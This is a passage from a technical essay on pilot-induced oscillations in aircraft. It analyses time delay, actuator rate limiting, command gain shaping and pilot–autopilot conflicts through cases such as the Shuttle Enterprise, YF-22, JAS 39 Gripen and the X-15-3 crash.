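Smith's analysis can explain the flight with much less delay than that. Smith treats the pilot as a pure gain with no delay, as in synchronous control. With 0.1 seconds of waiting and computing time, the attitude in Smith's model trailed the stick by half a cycle at about 3.5 rad/s, the frequency at which such a pilot would sustain an oscillation. Haise moved the stick at 3 to 3.5 rad/s during the flight.

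A 0.1-second delay cut the pilot gain needed to cause a PIO by at least half. A pilot who had been flying with the usual gain margin of about 1.5 would then be past that threshold without changing how they flew.

The stick made the problem worse because it used command gain shaping, in which larger deflections command disproportionately more response. This gives the pilot fine control near the center and enough authority for a hard maneuver. By Smith's formula, moving the stick 10 degrees instead of 5 roughly tripled the commanded pitch rate, so when a pilot makes larger corrections to stop a growing swing, the effective gain rises too. Powers reports that oscillations in simulations of the orbiter almost never grew slowly and that, once they began to grow, they quickly led to loss of control.

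Rate limiting added more lag. Smith calculated that with stick inputs of 10 degrees to each side, as in the flight, the elevons would reach their speed limit at 2.5 to 3 rad/s, just below the frequency at which Haise was moving the stick. At the largest inputs, the limit added about 70 degrees of lag to the attitude response. By comparison, a quarter-second delay adds about 45 degrees at the frequency of Haise's inputs.

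Riley and Miller tested whether delay alone could cause the oscillation. They gave their simulated orbiter perfect actuators with no speed limit, removed almost all of its delays, and then added delay back in steps of 0.125 seconds. Two astronauts, two research pilots and a simulation engineer each tried to keep their sights on a target aircraft for a minute at a time. One of the astronauts had flown *Enterprise* in the glide tests. The target grew larger during each run to make them control more tightly, as they would just before landing.

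All five noticed the smaller delays, but PIOs began only at about 0.25 seconds. At that delay, the pilots' handling ratings had worsened from 3 to between 4.5 and 6. Delay alone was therefore enough to cause PIOs, at least in this task. When two of the pilots and the engineer also held an audio tone steady with the other hand, ratings generally worsened by another point or two. Riley and Miller noted that the threshold roughly matched the real orbiter's delay, but the match is loose because the tested delays were widely spaced and the simulator's own display added almost 0.05 seconds.

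The engineer tolerated more delay than the others, maintaining the same accuracy until the delay reached 0.375 seconds. The engineer moved the stick in short pulses rather than continuously, which made the delay easier to detect and allow for.

Flight experiments also supported a combination of causes. In 1978, pilots flew a simulation of the orbiter in the Total In-Flight Simulator, a transport plane that can imitate the motion of other aircraft. Shafer reports in *In-Flight Simulation Studies at the NASA Dryden Flight Research Facility* that these flights confirmed the effects of the time delay, the pilot's position near the center of rotation, and the elevons' speed limit.

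### Adding delay to a real aircraft

The Shuttle program also wanted to know how much delay pilots could handle in real landings. NASA tested this with an F-8, a Navy fighter it had converted to digital fly-by-wire. Its pilots could select an extra delay from the cockpit and fly steep, fast approaches like the orbiter's. Unlike *Enterprise*, the F-8 had an engine and could go around. In eight flights in April 1978, four pilots made 57 approaches, which according to Tomayko would have taken *Enterprise* more than a year.

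*In-Flight Evaluation of Pure Time Delays in Pitch and Roll* (Berry, 1985) describes the whole experiment, which included 16 flights and 170 evaluations. The pilots added 0.02, 0.06, 0.1, 0.14 or 0.2 seconds to the F-8's own delay of about 0.13 seconds, in pitch or roll. The extra delay affected only the pilot's commands and did not slow the automatic damping. The experiment therefore isolated the pilot's part in the problem better than the orbiter did, because delay in the orbiter could affect both the commands and the damping.

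The pilots flew four tasks:

- a normal landing anywhere on a runway 15,000 feet long and 300 feet wide;
- a landing at a marker 5,000 feet along the runway;
- a landing at the same marker after approaching in line with the runway's edge and moving across to the center from a height of 100 feet;
- close formation flying, in which the pilot moved quickly into position near another aircraft and held it there.

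Pilots' ratings worsened steadily as delay increased, at a rate that depended strongly on the task. In pitch, landings that began off to one side were about twice as sensitive to delay as straight-in landings, according to Shafer. In roll, formation flying was the most sensitive task in calm air. Turbulence had an even larger effect, severely worsening the roll ratings for otherwise easy landings. With only 0.06 seconds of added delay, one pilot got into a roll PIO after a crosswind gust near the ground and rated the aircraft 6. Another pilot, flying in formation with 0.14 seconds of added delay, could escape the oscillation only by abandoning the task, and rated the aircraft 7.

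The pilots knew which delay they had selected and usually went from the shortest to the longest, so they may have expected the aircraft to get worse. Berry defends the ratings on the grounds that the test pilots were experienced, did not know each other's scores, and agreed well when they repeated a setting. Expectation could still have exaggerated the overall trend, but it explains the differences between tasks less convincingly and does not explain the oscillations that the instruments recorded.

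These results also limit what we can conclude from the first four *Enterprise* landings, because a rating of 2 on an open lakebed was little indication of how the same vehicle would handle when the pilot had to reach a particular spot. Riley and Miller listed the specified touchdown spot only as a possible, lesser contributor to the PIO, but the F-8 flights suggest that it mattered more than that. NASA seems to have reached the same conclusion, because it later let the orbiter's speed determine where the pilot touched down.

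### The F-8's own oscillation

On 18 April 1978, John Manke was flying the last of six fast approaches with 0.1 seconds of added delay. He touched the runway at about 265 knots and pulled up to take off again. The nose seems to have risen a little too far. Manke pushed it down, overcorrected, and nearly drove it into the runway. The aircraft settled into a steady climb after more than five corrections.

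The added delay was only part of the problem. As Manke raised the nose after the touchdown, the landing gear compressed suddenly, and the resulting signals from the motion sensors caused the software to switch off the control mode he had been using. The aircraft dropped into a more basic mode that was harder to fly, so its handling changed partway through the takeoff. Manke switched off the added delay and turned on the automatic pitch damping, which helped end the oscillation.

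Another F-8 pilot, Tom McMurtry, had experienced a milder version of the same problem eleven days earlier. When the delays became long, he found himself pulsing the controls, much as the engineer had done in Riley and Miller's simulator, and was surprised by how well he could adapt. This skill can hide problems in testing, because a good pilot can make an aircraft with delayed controls look acceptable until something happens that leaves no time to wait between pulses.

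### What engineers knew beforehand

Smith writes that earlier studies had predicted the orbiter's susceptibility to PIO, citing an analysis of its aerodynamics and simulator studies that ran alongside the glide tests. But the cited reports date from 1979 and 1978, after the flight. Some of the simulator results may have existed before 26 October 1977, but Smith does not say that anyone had them when NASA approved the runway landing. Riley and Miller call the fifth landing the first indication of a PIO problem.

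No warning stopped the attempt, most likely because the earlier tests had been too easy. Pilots had spent thousands of hours in Shuttle simulators without exposing the problem. According to Powers, most of the early landing studies used a stationary cockpit and an undemanding task, so they showed hardly any tendency to oscillate. The simulator results and four good landings gave NASA plenty of favorable evidence, nearly all of it from conditions in which the pilot did not need high gain.

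More realistic simulators did not fully solve this problem, even when engineers knew what to look for. *Space Shuttle Pilot-Induced-Oscillation Research Testing* (Powers, 1984) compares the attempts to reproduce the event. In 1978, pilots landed the simulated orbiter in one of NASA's best moving simulators and found no significant PIO tendency in normal landings. It was unclear whether the orbiter model or the simulator was wrong. When pilots flew the same predicted model in the air, using the Total In-Flight Simulator, the PIO tendency appeared, which showed that the moving simulator was at fault.

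NASA then tried a ground simulator with 60 feet of vertical travel. The pilots had to correct a 150-foot sideways offset from a height of 100 feet, and an upward or downward gust hit them at 50 feet. They still reported less PIO tendency than in the air, although their average handling ratings from the two simulators were within half a point of each other. They said they worried about both PIO and the flight path in the air, but mainly about the flight path on the ground.

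Engineers eventually reproduced the oscillation reliably in a simple, stationary cockpit. They dropped the landing and gave the pilot ten seconds to line up with a target 100 feet ahead without overshooting it. They had chosen the distance and time limit to match the oscillation frequency recorded on *Enterprise*, so they could not have designed this test before the flight.

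## Why did fly-by-wire fighters go from docile to uncontrollable in seconds?

The crossover model treats an aircraft's gain and lag as fixed, but in many aircraft both change with how far the pilot moves the stick. Two features that cause this are control surfaces that reach a speed limit and command gain shaping. *Enterprise* had both, as do many fighters. Such an aircraft can have what test pilots call a cliff, where it handles well while the pilot makes small corrections but becomes unstable once the corrections grow, with no stage in between to warn the pilot.

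### A refueling test that went wrong at contact

One of the clearest examples involves the F-14, a US Navy fighter that was not fly-by-wire. Pushrods connected its stick to the hydraulic actuators that moved the tail. Between October 1990 and March 1991, the Navy tested whether a pilot could still refuel in flight and land after losing both main hydraulic systems. A backup system could move the tail, but at only 10 degrees per second instead of 35.

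The test team knew that a slow tail might cause an oscillation, so it worked up to the refueling by flying closer to the tanker each time. According to the team's account, reproduced in the National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997), the F-14 handled well until its refueling probe was about 5 feet from the basket at the end of the tanker's hose. When the probe made contact, a violent pitch oscillation began. The pilot cut the engines to idle and extended the speed brakes, but by the time the probe came free, the F-14 was above the tanker's tail and banked 90 degrees. A chase aircraft 500 feet to the side had to maneuver hard to avoid it.

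Recordings from a second, similar event show why the earlier steps gave no warning. Until the last 2 or 3 feet, the pilot had been flying in formation with the tanker's fuselage, which required precision only to within a few feet. Then the pilot began aiming at the basket, which required precision to within inches. In the seconds before contact, the pilot's stick movements tripled in size and commanded the tail to move faster than it could.

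Klyde compared the Navy's recordings of several refueling attempts. At 200 knots, with the automatic damping off but the tail moving at its normal speed, the pilot rated the handling 5. Two attempts at the same speed on the backup system, which moved the tail more slowly, both received a 10, meaning uncontrollable. The slow tail most likely explains the difference, but it was not the F-14's only weakness, since an attempt at 307 knots without automatic damping received an 8 with no significant rate limiting.

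### How a sine wave becomes a triangle

Suppose the pilot's stick commands a control surface to swing smoothly back and forth by *A* degrees to each side at a frequency ω. The commanded position changes fastest as it passes through the middle, at *A*·ω degrees per second. If the surface's top speed is *V*, it can follow the whole swing as long as *A*·ω is no greater than *V*. The frequency at which it starts to fall behind, the onset frequency, is therefore the rate limit divided by the amplitude:

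ω_onset = V / A

A control surface reaches its rate limit at a lower frequency when the swing is larger. A surface that can move at 40 degrees per second can follow a 5-degree swing up to 8 rad/s, but a 15-degree swing only up to 2.7 rad/s.

Just above onset, the surface falls behind during the fastest part of the swing, catches up near the peak, and follows the command again for a while. At higher frequencies it never follows the command. It moves at top speed in one direction until it meets the command coming back, then moves back at top speed, so a smooth command wave produces a triangular wave of surface movement.

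The lag follows from the geometry of the triangle. The surface has a quarter of a cycle, π/(2ω) seconds, to travel from the middle to its peak, so the peak is πV/(2ω) degrees. When the surface reaches that peak, the command has already passed its own and fallen back to the same position. The time between the two peaks, as a fraction of a cycle, is the added lag:

added lag = arccos [ (π/2) · (ω_onset / ω) ]

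To find the gain, engineers use a describing function, which replaces the triangular wave with the sine wave that best matches it. That sine wave's amplitude is 8/π² of the triangle's peak, so as a fraction of the command the gain is:

gain = (4/π) · (ω_onset / ω)

Both formulas apply once rate limiting is fully developed, above √(1 + π²/4) ≈ 1.862 times the onset frequency. At that frequency, the returning command is moving at exactly *V* when the surface meets it. At lower frequencies, the command is moving more slowly when they meet, so the surface can follow it for part of the cycle.

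The table shows the effect of an ideal rate limiter, one with no other lag. The values for 1.2 and 1.7 come from applying the same method to the partly clipped wave.

| Frequency as a multiple of onset | Gain | Added lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1.00 | 0° |
| 1.2 | 0.97 | 4° |
| 1.7 | 0.75 | 25° |
| 1.862 | 0.68 | 32° |
| 3 | 0.42 | 58° |
| 5 | 0.25 | 72° |

The multiple is also the command's highest speed divided by the surface's top speed, so it rises if the pilot makes the same movement faster or a larger movement at the same frequency. If an F-14 pilot had tripled the size of inputs that were just below onset, at the same frequency, the tail's response would have gained about 58 degrees of lag.

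Real actuators behave slightly differently because they lag somewhat even when they are not rate limited. Klyde simulated an actuator with a top speed of 40 degrees per second, using a command that oscillated at 5 rad/s. With a 9-degree swing, the commanded speed peaked at 45 degrees per second, just above the limit, and the surface still followed almost normally. With a 15-degree swing, rate limiting added about 25 degrees of lag, compared with 33 degrees from the formula. Klyde and Mitchell report that rate limiting raised the total delay in this case from 0.05 to 0.15 seconds.

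### How much extra stick it takes

The National Research Council committee gave an example of how quickly rate limiting can destabilize a pilot and aircraft. The aircraft handles very well, the total effective delay is 0.3 seconds, and the pilot is flying with a phase margin of about 25 degrees. The control surface commands are close to the onset of rate limiting. Then the task gets harder, and the pilot moves the stick 10 to 20 percent further. According to the committee, this can add 25 degrees of lag and remove the whole phase margin.

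The crossover model gives the frequency of the resulting oscillation. Of the 180 degrees of lag required, the integrator supplies 90 and rate limiting 25, which leaves 65 for the delay:

57.3 · ω · 0.3 = 65, so ω = 3.8 rad/s

A frequency of 3.8 rad/s is one swing every 1.7 seconds. The committee gives about 3.5 rad/s, which is slightly too low for its assumptions. At 3.8 rad/s, 25 degrees of lag is equivalent to about 0.12 seconds of extra delay. The aircraft initially contributed only about 0.1 seconds of delay, so the delay the pilot experiences from the aircraft more than doubles within a few stick movements.

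The figure of 10 to 20 percent is harder to justify. In the table, going 20 percent past onset adds only 4 degrees of lag, and the lag doesn't reach 25 degrees until about 70 percent past onset. At that point the surface's response is also a quarter smaller, which weakens the pilot's corrections and so works against the oscillation. Elsewhere, the National Research Council notes that the sudden loss of stability in its example requires an initial phase margin below 20 degrees. Combining the formulas for fully developed rate limiting with the crossover model gives nearly the same threshold, 19 degrees, at ω_c·τ = π²/8.

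A pilot with the usual gain margin of 1.5 has a phase margin of about 30 degrees, so in this simple model rate limiting alone would not normally cause an oscillation. Something else has to reduce the margin first. The pilot may tighten control, as the F-14 pilot did at the basket, or the flight control system may raise the gain as the stick moves further.

### Command gain shaping

Almost all fly-by-wire systems use command gain shaping. In the simplest version, each degree of stick deflection produces a fixed amount of command up to a breakpoint *a*, and each degree beyond it produces *R* times as much. The committee describes an *R* of 3 as moderate.

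If the pilot's stick movements peak at *A*, beyond the breakpoint, the part up to *a* counts once and the rest counts *R* times. Dividing the total by *A* gives the average gain at the peak, relative to the gain for small movements:

relative gain = [a + R(A − a)] / A = R − (R − 1) · a/A

With *R* = 3, this is 3 − 2*a*/*A*. A pilot with a gain margin of 1.5 reaches the stability limit when the relative gain is 1.5:

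3 − 2a/A = 1.5, so A = (4/3)a

If the breakpoint is 3 centimeters from the center, the loop is stable while the pilot's stick movements stay within 3 centimeters and unstable once they exceed 4. If *R* were 1.5 or less, no stick movement could use up the whole margin.

This calculation somewhat exaggerates the danger because it uses only the peak of each movement, and the stick spends part of every cycle inside the breakpoint, where the gain is lower. A describing function covers the whole cycle and puts the limit at about 1.58*a* instead of 1.33*a*. Designers also often smooth the change in slope, so the gain rises more gradually.

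Gain shaping adds no lag itself, but it makes rate limiting more likely. With *R* = 3, moving the stick to twice the breakpoint produces four times the command produced at the breakpoint. If the surfaces move in proportion to the command, the onset frequency falls to a quarter of its value at the breakpoint. A pilot trying to correct a growing oscillation can therefore lose the gain margin first, then the phase margin as the surfaces reach their top speed.

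### Small tests and large upsets

In a linear system, the size of an oscillation does not affect whether it grows or dies away, so engineers can test stability with small, safe inputs. With rate limiting, these tests no longer show that the system is stable for larger inputs, because a slight increase in input can make a small oscillation jump to a much larger one, an effect called jump resonance.

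*Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs* (Andrievsky, Kudryashova and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated a related effect in a computer model of the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft. The model included a pilot with a 0.2-second delay and a tail that could move at no more than 15 degrees per second. With the same pilot and aircraft, the motion died away after a small initial disturbance but settled into a lasting oscillation after one three times as large.

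The oscillation is "hidden" because slightly disturbing the aircraft from steady flight would not reveal it. Andrievsky and colleagues also warn that describing functions are only an approximation, which can miss real oscillations or predict ones that do not exist. Their result applies to one pilot model with fixed settings, whereas a real pilot might adapt or let go. But it explains how a careful test program can collect only good results from an aircraft that is close to suddenly becoming uncontrollable.

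The F-14 team had followed the standard practice of approaching a dangerous condition gradually, which works only if the aircraft gets worse gradually too.

### The YF-22

The YF-22, a demonstrator for the US Air Force's F-22 fighter, had both gain shaping and rate limiting. On 25 April 1992, its pilot made two low passes over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base. After the first pass, the pilot raised the landing gear and climbed away normally. After the second, the pilot used the afterburners and raised the gear, and the aircraft began to pitch up and down about 40 feet above the runway. It hit the runway after four or five swings. The pilot escaped, but the aircraft was beyond repair.

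Investigators found no malfunction. The YF-22 could tilt its engine exhaust to help pitch the nose, a feature called thrust vectoring. Engineers had tuned the control system with thrust vectoring for high altitude and steep nose angles to the airflow, where the pilot might need to push the nose down quickly to recover from a stall. They had not designed or analyzed that setting for slow flight near the ground. Test procedures therefore required pilots to switch thrust vectoring off at low altitude, but the test team had left it on.

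Raising the gear with thrust vectoring on suddenly made the stick more sensitive, so the same movement commanded a much faster pitch rate. Just before the oscillation, fairly small stick movements were already driving the tail close to its top speed of 60 degrees per second.

Rate limiting kept the tail and exhaust nozzles moving at top speed for nearly all of the oscillation. The oscillation had a frequency of 0.67 Hz, so each quarter of a cycle lasted 0.37 seconds. In that time, the tail could travel 22 degrees at its top speed of 60 degrees per second, and its recorded peak was about 20. The nozzles could travel 15 degrees at 40 degrees per second, and they reached about 14. Neither the tail nor the nozzles reached the end of their travel, so the problem was their speed rather than their range.

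The National Research Council committee identified the change in stick sensitivity as the trigger. This fits the recordings, which show a large increase in pitch response right after the gear came up. It does not fully explain why the first pass was uneventful, since the pilot had raised the gear then too. The first pass may not have required the larger stick movements that later set off the oscillation. Later simulations did not reproduce the event.

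The crash prompted the Air Force to fund a research program on PIO. For that program, Klyde, McRuer and Myers cataloged recorded oscillations, including those of the YF-16, F-14 and YF-22, in *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory* (1995).

### The YF-16 and its stick

The YF-16 oscillated in roll on its unplanned first flight in 1974. It was among the first fly-by-wire fighters, and its stick measured how hard the pilot pushed rather than how far the stick moved. Klyde links this type of stick to several early fly-by-wire PIOs.

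The right sensitivity is hard to choose for a stick that measures force. Pilots can judge the size of a command on a conventional stick by the position of their hand, but on a force stick they have only the pressure to go by, and people tend to push harder under stress. Finding a compromise for the production F-16 took a study of 19 configurations with 34 pilots.

### The JAS 39

Sweden lost two JAS 39 Gripen fighters in accidents that involved rate limiting. Published lists give different dates for the first. The second happened in 1993 at the Stockholm Water Festival, in front of a large crowd.

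The pilot rolled the aircraft sharply to level its wings before accelerating past the spectators. The command drove the control surfaces to the end of their travel and soon afterward to their top speed. The aircraft rolled further than the pilot expected, so the pilot reversed the stick, again commanding the surfaces to move as far and as fast as they could. The nose then pitched up steeply. The pilot ejected 5.9 seconds after the trouble began, and nobody on the ground was hurt.

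The pilot first had trouble controlling roll, but the aircraft was lost because of its pitch response. The flight computers were also using the control surfaces to stabilize the aircraft, and when the surfaces were already moving as fast as they could, the automatic corrections stopped working. Saab's analysis found that the effective delay between the stick and the aircraft's pitch response rose from less than 0.1 seconds to about 0.8 seconds.

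If the pilot contributed 0.2 seconds of delay, the total delay rose from about 0.3 seconds to 1 second. By a rough estimate using the crossover model, this lowered the stability limit from 5.2 to 1.6 rad/s. To keep the loop stable, the pilot would have had to make corrections less than half as strong as usual while the aircraft was pitching up out of control. One oscillation at the new limit would have taken 4 seconds, leaving barely enough time for one and a half before the pilot ejected. This is consistent with the committee's view that the event ended as a divergence rather than an oscillation.

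The Tornado, a European strike aircraft, had a similar problem with shared control surfaces. During a low-level flight, a pilot misread two actions by the autopilot, switched it off and immediately tried to counteract them. The tail surfaces, which controlled both pitch and roll, were soon moving as fast as they could. Because the computers gave priority to pitch, as the Shuttle's did, the pilot's roll commands had no effect. The oscillation stopped when the pilot began searching the control panel for a switch and so stopped correcting the motion.

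### Why the pilot cannot feel it

On some older aircraft, a valve produced the resistance that warned pilots of rate limiting. Moving the stick opened the valve to let hydraulic fluid into the actuator, and the further the valve opened, the faster the control surface moved. Once fully open, the valve hit a mechanical stop, and the pilot could then move the stick only as fast as the surface followed.

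This also limited the delay, because the surface could lag behind the stick only by the valve travel, typically equivalent to about 2 degrees of surface movement. At a top speed of 40 degrees per second, 2 degrees takes a twentieth of a second. The stick kept the pilot from making the large, fast movements that would have put the surface further behind.

Later designs let the stick keep moving after the valve had opened fully, which removed the resistance even before fly-by-wire. Fly-by-wire then removed the mechanical connection. A spring or a similar device now pushes back on the stick according to the stick's position, not the surface's. The pilot can move the stick from one side to the other while the surfaces are still traveling in the opposite direction, and the stick feels the same as usual.

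The only sign left is the aircraft's response, which arrives late, is weaker than the pilot expects, and is easy to misread. A pilot who thinks the aircraft is responding too weakly will naturally move the stick further, which increases the lag. A pilot may also conclude that something has broken, as the YF-22 pilot did.

Designers of fly-by-wire aircraft can avoid this by using motors to move the stick or push back on it. Motors move the Boeing 777's control column, but the sidesticks in Airbus airliners don't have them.

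### Does rate limiting start the oscillation or only make it worse?

Control surfaces reach their top speed (rate limiting) in most severe PIOs, but that does not show that rate limiting caused the oscillation. Any oscillation that grows large enough will require the surfaces to move faster than they can. The traditional explanation is that excessive lag elsewhere in the system starts the oscillation, and rate limiting occurs only once the swings are large.

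Rate limiting fits the Boeing 777's oscillation at touchdown, when the elevators reached their top speed of 40 to 45 degrees per second, but the aircraft had a tendency to oscillate before rate limiting played any part. When Boeing later had a pilot try to hold a precise pitch attitude on the runway, a small, essentially linear oscillation appeared. It disappeared when the pilot switched to a simpler control mode.

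The X-15 is evidence for the other side. On its first flight, in June 1959, it had a severe pitch oscillation just before landing, during which the tail moved at its maximum rate of 15 degrees per second. Klyde and Mitchell found that, by the usual linear tests, the aircraft should not have been prone to PIO. Without rate limiting, a pilot moving the stick in time with the swing could have sustained an oscillation only at 5.3 rad/s, but the real one was at 3.3 rad/s. When Klyde included rate limiting, the predicted frequency fell to 2.6 rad/s, closer but too low. A different pilot model matched 3.3 rad/s exactly, though Klyde had chosen its settings to do so.

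The X-15 calculation makes it likely that rate limiting was necessary to keep the oscillation going. It is weaker evidence about how the oscillation began, because something first had to make the pilot move the stick far enough to reach the limit.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that varied the rate limit and kept the rest of the aircraft the same. It was the 1997 flight experiment in which capping the elevator's speed had improved one simulated aircraft's handling. Students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew three simulated aircraft with seven different limits, from 10 to 157 degrees per second:

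| Simulated aircraft | What happened as the limit fell |
|---|---|
| Naturally stable and responsive | No PIO, even at 10 degrees per second, although handling became worse |
| The same aircraft with a filter that added lag | PIO ratings rose to 4 and 5 at the lowest limits |
| Very unstable, but made to fly like the first by automatic control | At least one growing PIO at every limit below 157 degrees per second |

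The first and third aircraft felt alike to the pilot as long as the elevator could keep up, but the third needed fast elevator movements just to stay stable. When its elevator reached its maximum speed, the pilot was suddenly flying the underlying unstable aircraft, with added lag. With elevator speed capped at 20 degrees per second, all three pilots rated the third aircraft uncontrollable. Yet in a recorded run without the cap, the elevator had moved more slowly than that more than 90 percent of the time, so its average speed would not have revealed the danger.

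This experiment shows that rate limiting can cause a PIO in an aircraft that would otherwise fly well, but can also be harmless. Klyde and Mitchell accept both conclusions and add that a PIO can itself cause rate limiting. In 1997, the National Research Council committee had argued that researchers were paying too little attention to rate limiting as a possible trigger. The experiment supports that view for aircraft that depend on automatic control for stability, but the traditional explanation still holds for aircraft that already have too much lag.

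The outcome also depends on the pilot. In a later ground simulation, seven pilots flew the unstable aircraft with the limit at 20 degrees per second. Six lost control in a growing oscillation. The seventh flew it twice and never reached the limit, because that pilot controlled the aircraft less tightly than the others. Klyde and Mitchell point out that if the seventh had been a manufacturer's chief test pilot, the company might have built the aircraft.

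## What happens when the machine changes while the pilot is adapting to it?

In the fighters, the aircraft's response changed because the pilot moved the stick further. It can also change because something fails, the pilot takes over from an autopilot, or a computer adjusts the controls during the flight. In each case, the pilot for a while keeps flying the aircraft as if it hadn't changed. This is called post-transition retention, and it can make the seconds after a change dangerous even if the aircraft was easy to fly before and would be easy to fly again with a little practice.

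### Flying the old aircraft

The crossover model shows how much harm pilots can do by controlling the aircraft the same way after it changes. Suppose the stick sets how fast the nose moves, and the pilot responds to each error after 0.18 seconds, the delay that McRuer and Krendel reported for this kind of control. The loop contains one integration and is stable at moderate gain. Then the automatic damping fails, and the stick sets the nose's acceleration instead. The loop now contains two integrations, which together add 180 degrees of lag, the limit for stability. The pilot's delay adds more, so each swing is larger than the last. An oscillation at 3 rad/s grows almost sixfold in each two-second cycle.

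Lowering the gain slows this growth but cannot stop it. The pilot has to let go or start responding to how fast the error is changing, and that usually requires noticing that the aircraft has changed. The pilot may not have time to do so. The T-38's oscillation became violent within a second.

Category III oscillations arise when the machine changes while the pilot is adapting to it. The National Research Council committee warns that they can be very severe if the change is large, as it was on the T-38 and the YF-12, a high-speed interceptor prototype. The YF-22 underwent the same kind of change when its stick sensitivity jumped as the landing gear came up.

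Full adjustment can take far longer than a few seconds. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* describes a modified F-15 fighter in which NASA could freeze one of the two moving tail surfaces. With one surface frozen, pulling the stick back produced half the usual pitching force and caused more roll than pitch. When a test pilot first tried to hold formation with this failure, the pilot reported a "real huge PIO tendency" and rated fine tracking 5 on the Cooper-Harper scale, where lower is better. On a later test day, the same pilot gave the same task a 3 with the same failure.

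Bosworth and Williams-Hayes attribute the improvement to familiarity. Without realizing it, the pilots had started moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. The two ratings show that an aircraft can handle much worse in the first few minutes after a failure than it does later. Because they come from different days, they can't establish exactly how long the learning took.

### Taking over from an autopilot

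A pilot who takes over from automation faces a version of the same problem. The pilot has been watching rather than controlling, so has had little chance to feel how the aircraft responds, and the autopilot may have been holding the controls in an unusual position. The National Research Council's *Precluding Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling* (1997) recommends that designers make mode changes consistent with what the pilot expects.

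In 1999, a Falcon 900 business jet was descending over Romania when its autopilot changed from a mode that held the rate of descent to one that held pitch attitude. Aviation Week's *Negative Habit Transfer, Part 1* recounts the official explanation that someone had probably selected a new altitude just as the autopilot was capturing the old one. The pilot, seeing no sign that the aircraft was about to level off, gently pulled on the control column, probably to help the autopilot. The autopilot disconnected, a violent pitch oscillation followed, and seven people in the cabin died. *Negative Habit Transfer, Part 2* reports that Romania's investigators asked for pilots to be trained with examples of both aircraft-pilot coupling and unsafe interactions with automation.

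A pilot and an autopilot can also work against each other without oscillating. On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, when the first officer accidentally selected go-around mode, which is for abandoning a landing and climbing. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which commanded a climb while the first officer pushed the column forward to continue the descent. The column moved the elevators, at the back of the tail, but the autopilot moved the whole horizontal stabilizer in front of them. As the first officer pushed the nose down, the autopilot kept turning the stabilizer in the nose-up direction.

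The crew disconnected the autopilot, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. When engine power rose, the nose pitched up steeply, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people aboard died.

A simple model shows why such a conflict is hard to notice. Suppose the autopilot wants a pitch attitude θ_a and the pilot wants a lower one, θ_p. Each moves its own control surface at a speed proportional to how far the attitude is from the one it wants, with strengths *k* and *m*, and the attitude depends on the sum of the two surfaces' effects. The attitude then settles between θ_a and θ_p, and looks steady. But neither side has what it wants, so both surfaces keep moving in opposite directions at the same rate:

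rate = [k·m / (k + m)] · (θ_a − θ_p)

The two efforts cancel until one surface reaches its limit or one side lets go. Then the other side's accumulated effort acts alone.

No oscillation developed at Nagoya because neither the first officer nor the autopilot reversed the other's correction and then overshot. The first officer was trying to lower the nose throughout, and the autopilot was acting to raise it. Delay makes an ordinary PIO possible, but it hardly matters in this model, because the two would oppose each other in the same way even if both responded instantly. The accident therefore resembles the divergences within aircraft-pilot coupling more than a PIO, and the usual remedies for lag would not have prevented it.

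### The loss of the X-15-3

At Nagoya, the autopilot followed fixed rules. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters during the flight, so the pilot may have to keep adjusting as the aircraft's responses change. Adaptive control is attractive when flight conditions vary widely, as they did for the X-15, which flew from thick air near the ground to the edge of space. The third X-15 had an adaptive system, the MH-96, built by Minneapolis Honeywell.

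The MH-96 kept its gain as high as it could. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain that when the gain gets too high, the loop between the computer and the actuators starts to oscillate at a known frequency. The system filtered out other frequencies and measured the size of this oscillation. It lowered the gain when the oscillation was larger than a set level and raised the gain when it was smaller.

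Errors in this measurement could leave the gain too low or too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements all contain some motion at the critical frequency, so they could lower the gain even when the loop was stable. Very large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide the telltale oscillation, and the gain would then keep rising until the loop became unstable.

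The system worked well for most of its 65 flights and had only two lasting failures. Pilots preferred it at high altitude but otherwise rated the aircraft about the same as the X-15s with fixed gains. Thompson and Welsh write that pilots tended to distrust the system at first and sometimes felt that it was flying the aircraft instead of them. They came to appreciate it with experience, but some distrusted it again after a bad encounter.

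On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the aircraft up to about 260,000 feet. One minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc and sent noise through the electrical system, which lowered the adaptive gains. The computer also used the gain to switch on and off the small thrusters that steered the aircraft where the air was too thin for control surfaces. They came on above 90 percent of maximum gain and went off below 60 percent, so they were off for most of the time above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit showed Adams that they were off.

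The X-15 drifted slowly off its heading. Adams switched to a separate manual control for the thrusters, but he apparently misread a display that had two modes, and steered the wrong way. At about 240,000 feet the aircraft was flying sideways, and it went into a spin.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving. During the spin, the large commands and rapid rotation had hidden the signals that normally lowered the gain, which had risen to its maximum. The gain should have fallen as the air thickened, but it didn't, and the pitch loop became unstable. The tail surfaces moved back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, completing a full cycle about every 1.5 seconds. Since the same surfaces controlled roll, Adams had lost control of both pitch and roll. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, killing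 him.

Thompson and Welsh describe the final oscillation as an instability between the adaptive system and its actuators, like the first of the two oscillations on the T-38, so it was not strictly a PIO. Adams may still have contributed to it, because Thompson and Welsh could not tell whether his commands or the system's own had kept the gain from falling.

### What the adaptive system was responsible for

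*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) describes the 3-65 crash as the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Investigators agree that the X-15's adaptive system, the MH-96, was involved, but disagree about how much of the accident it explains.

Thompson and Welsh blamed the final instability partly on adaptation. Faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the instability, but the whole purpose of an adaptive system was to cope with such practical compromises. The system had worked as designed, but the designers had not considered this combination of conditions and pilot behavior.

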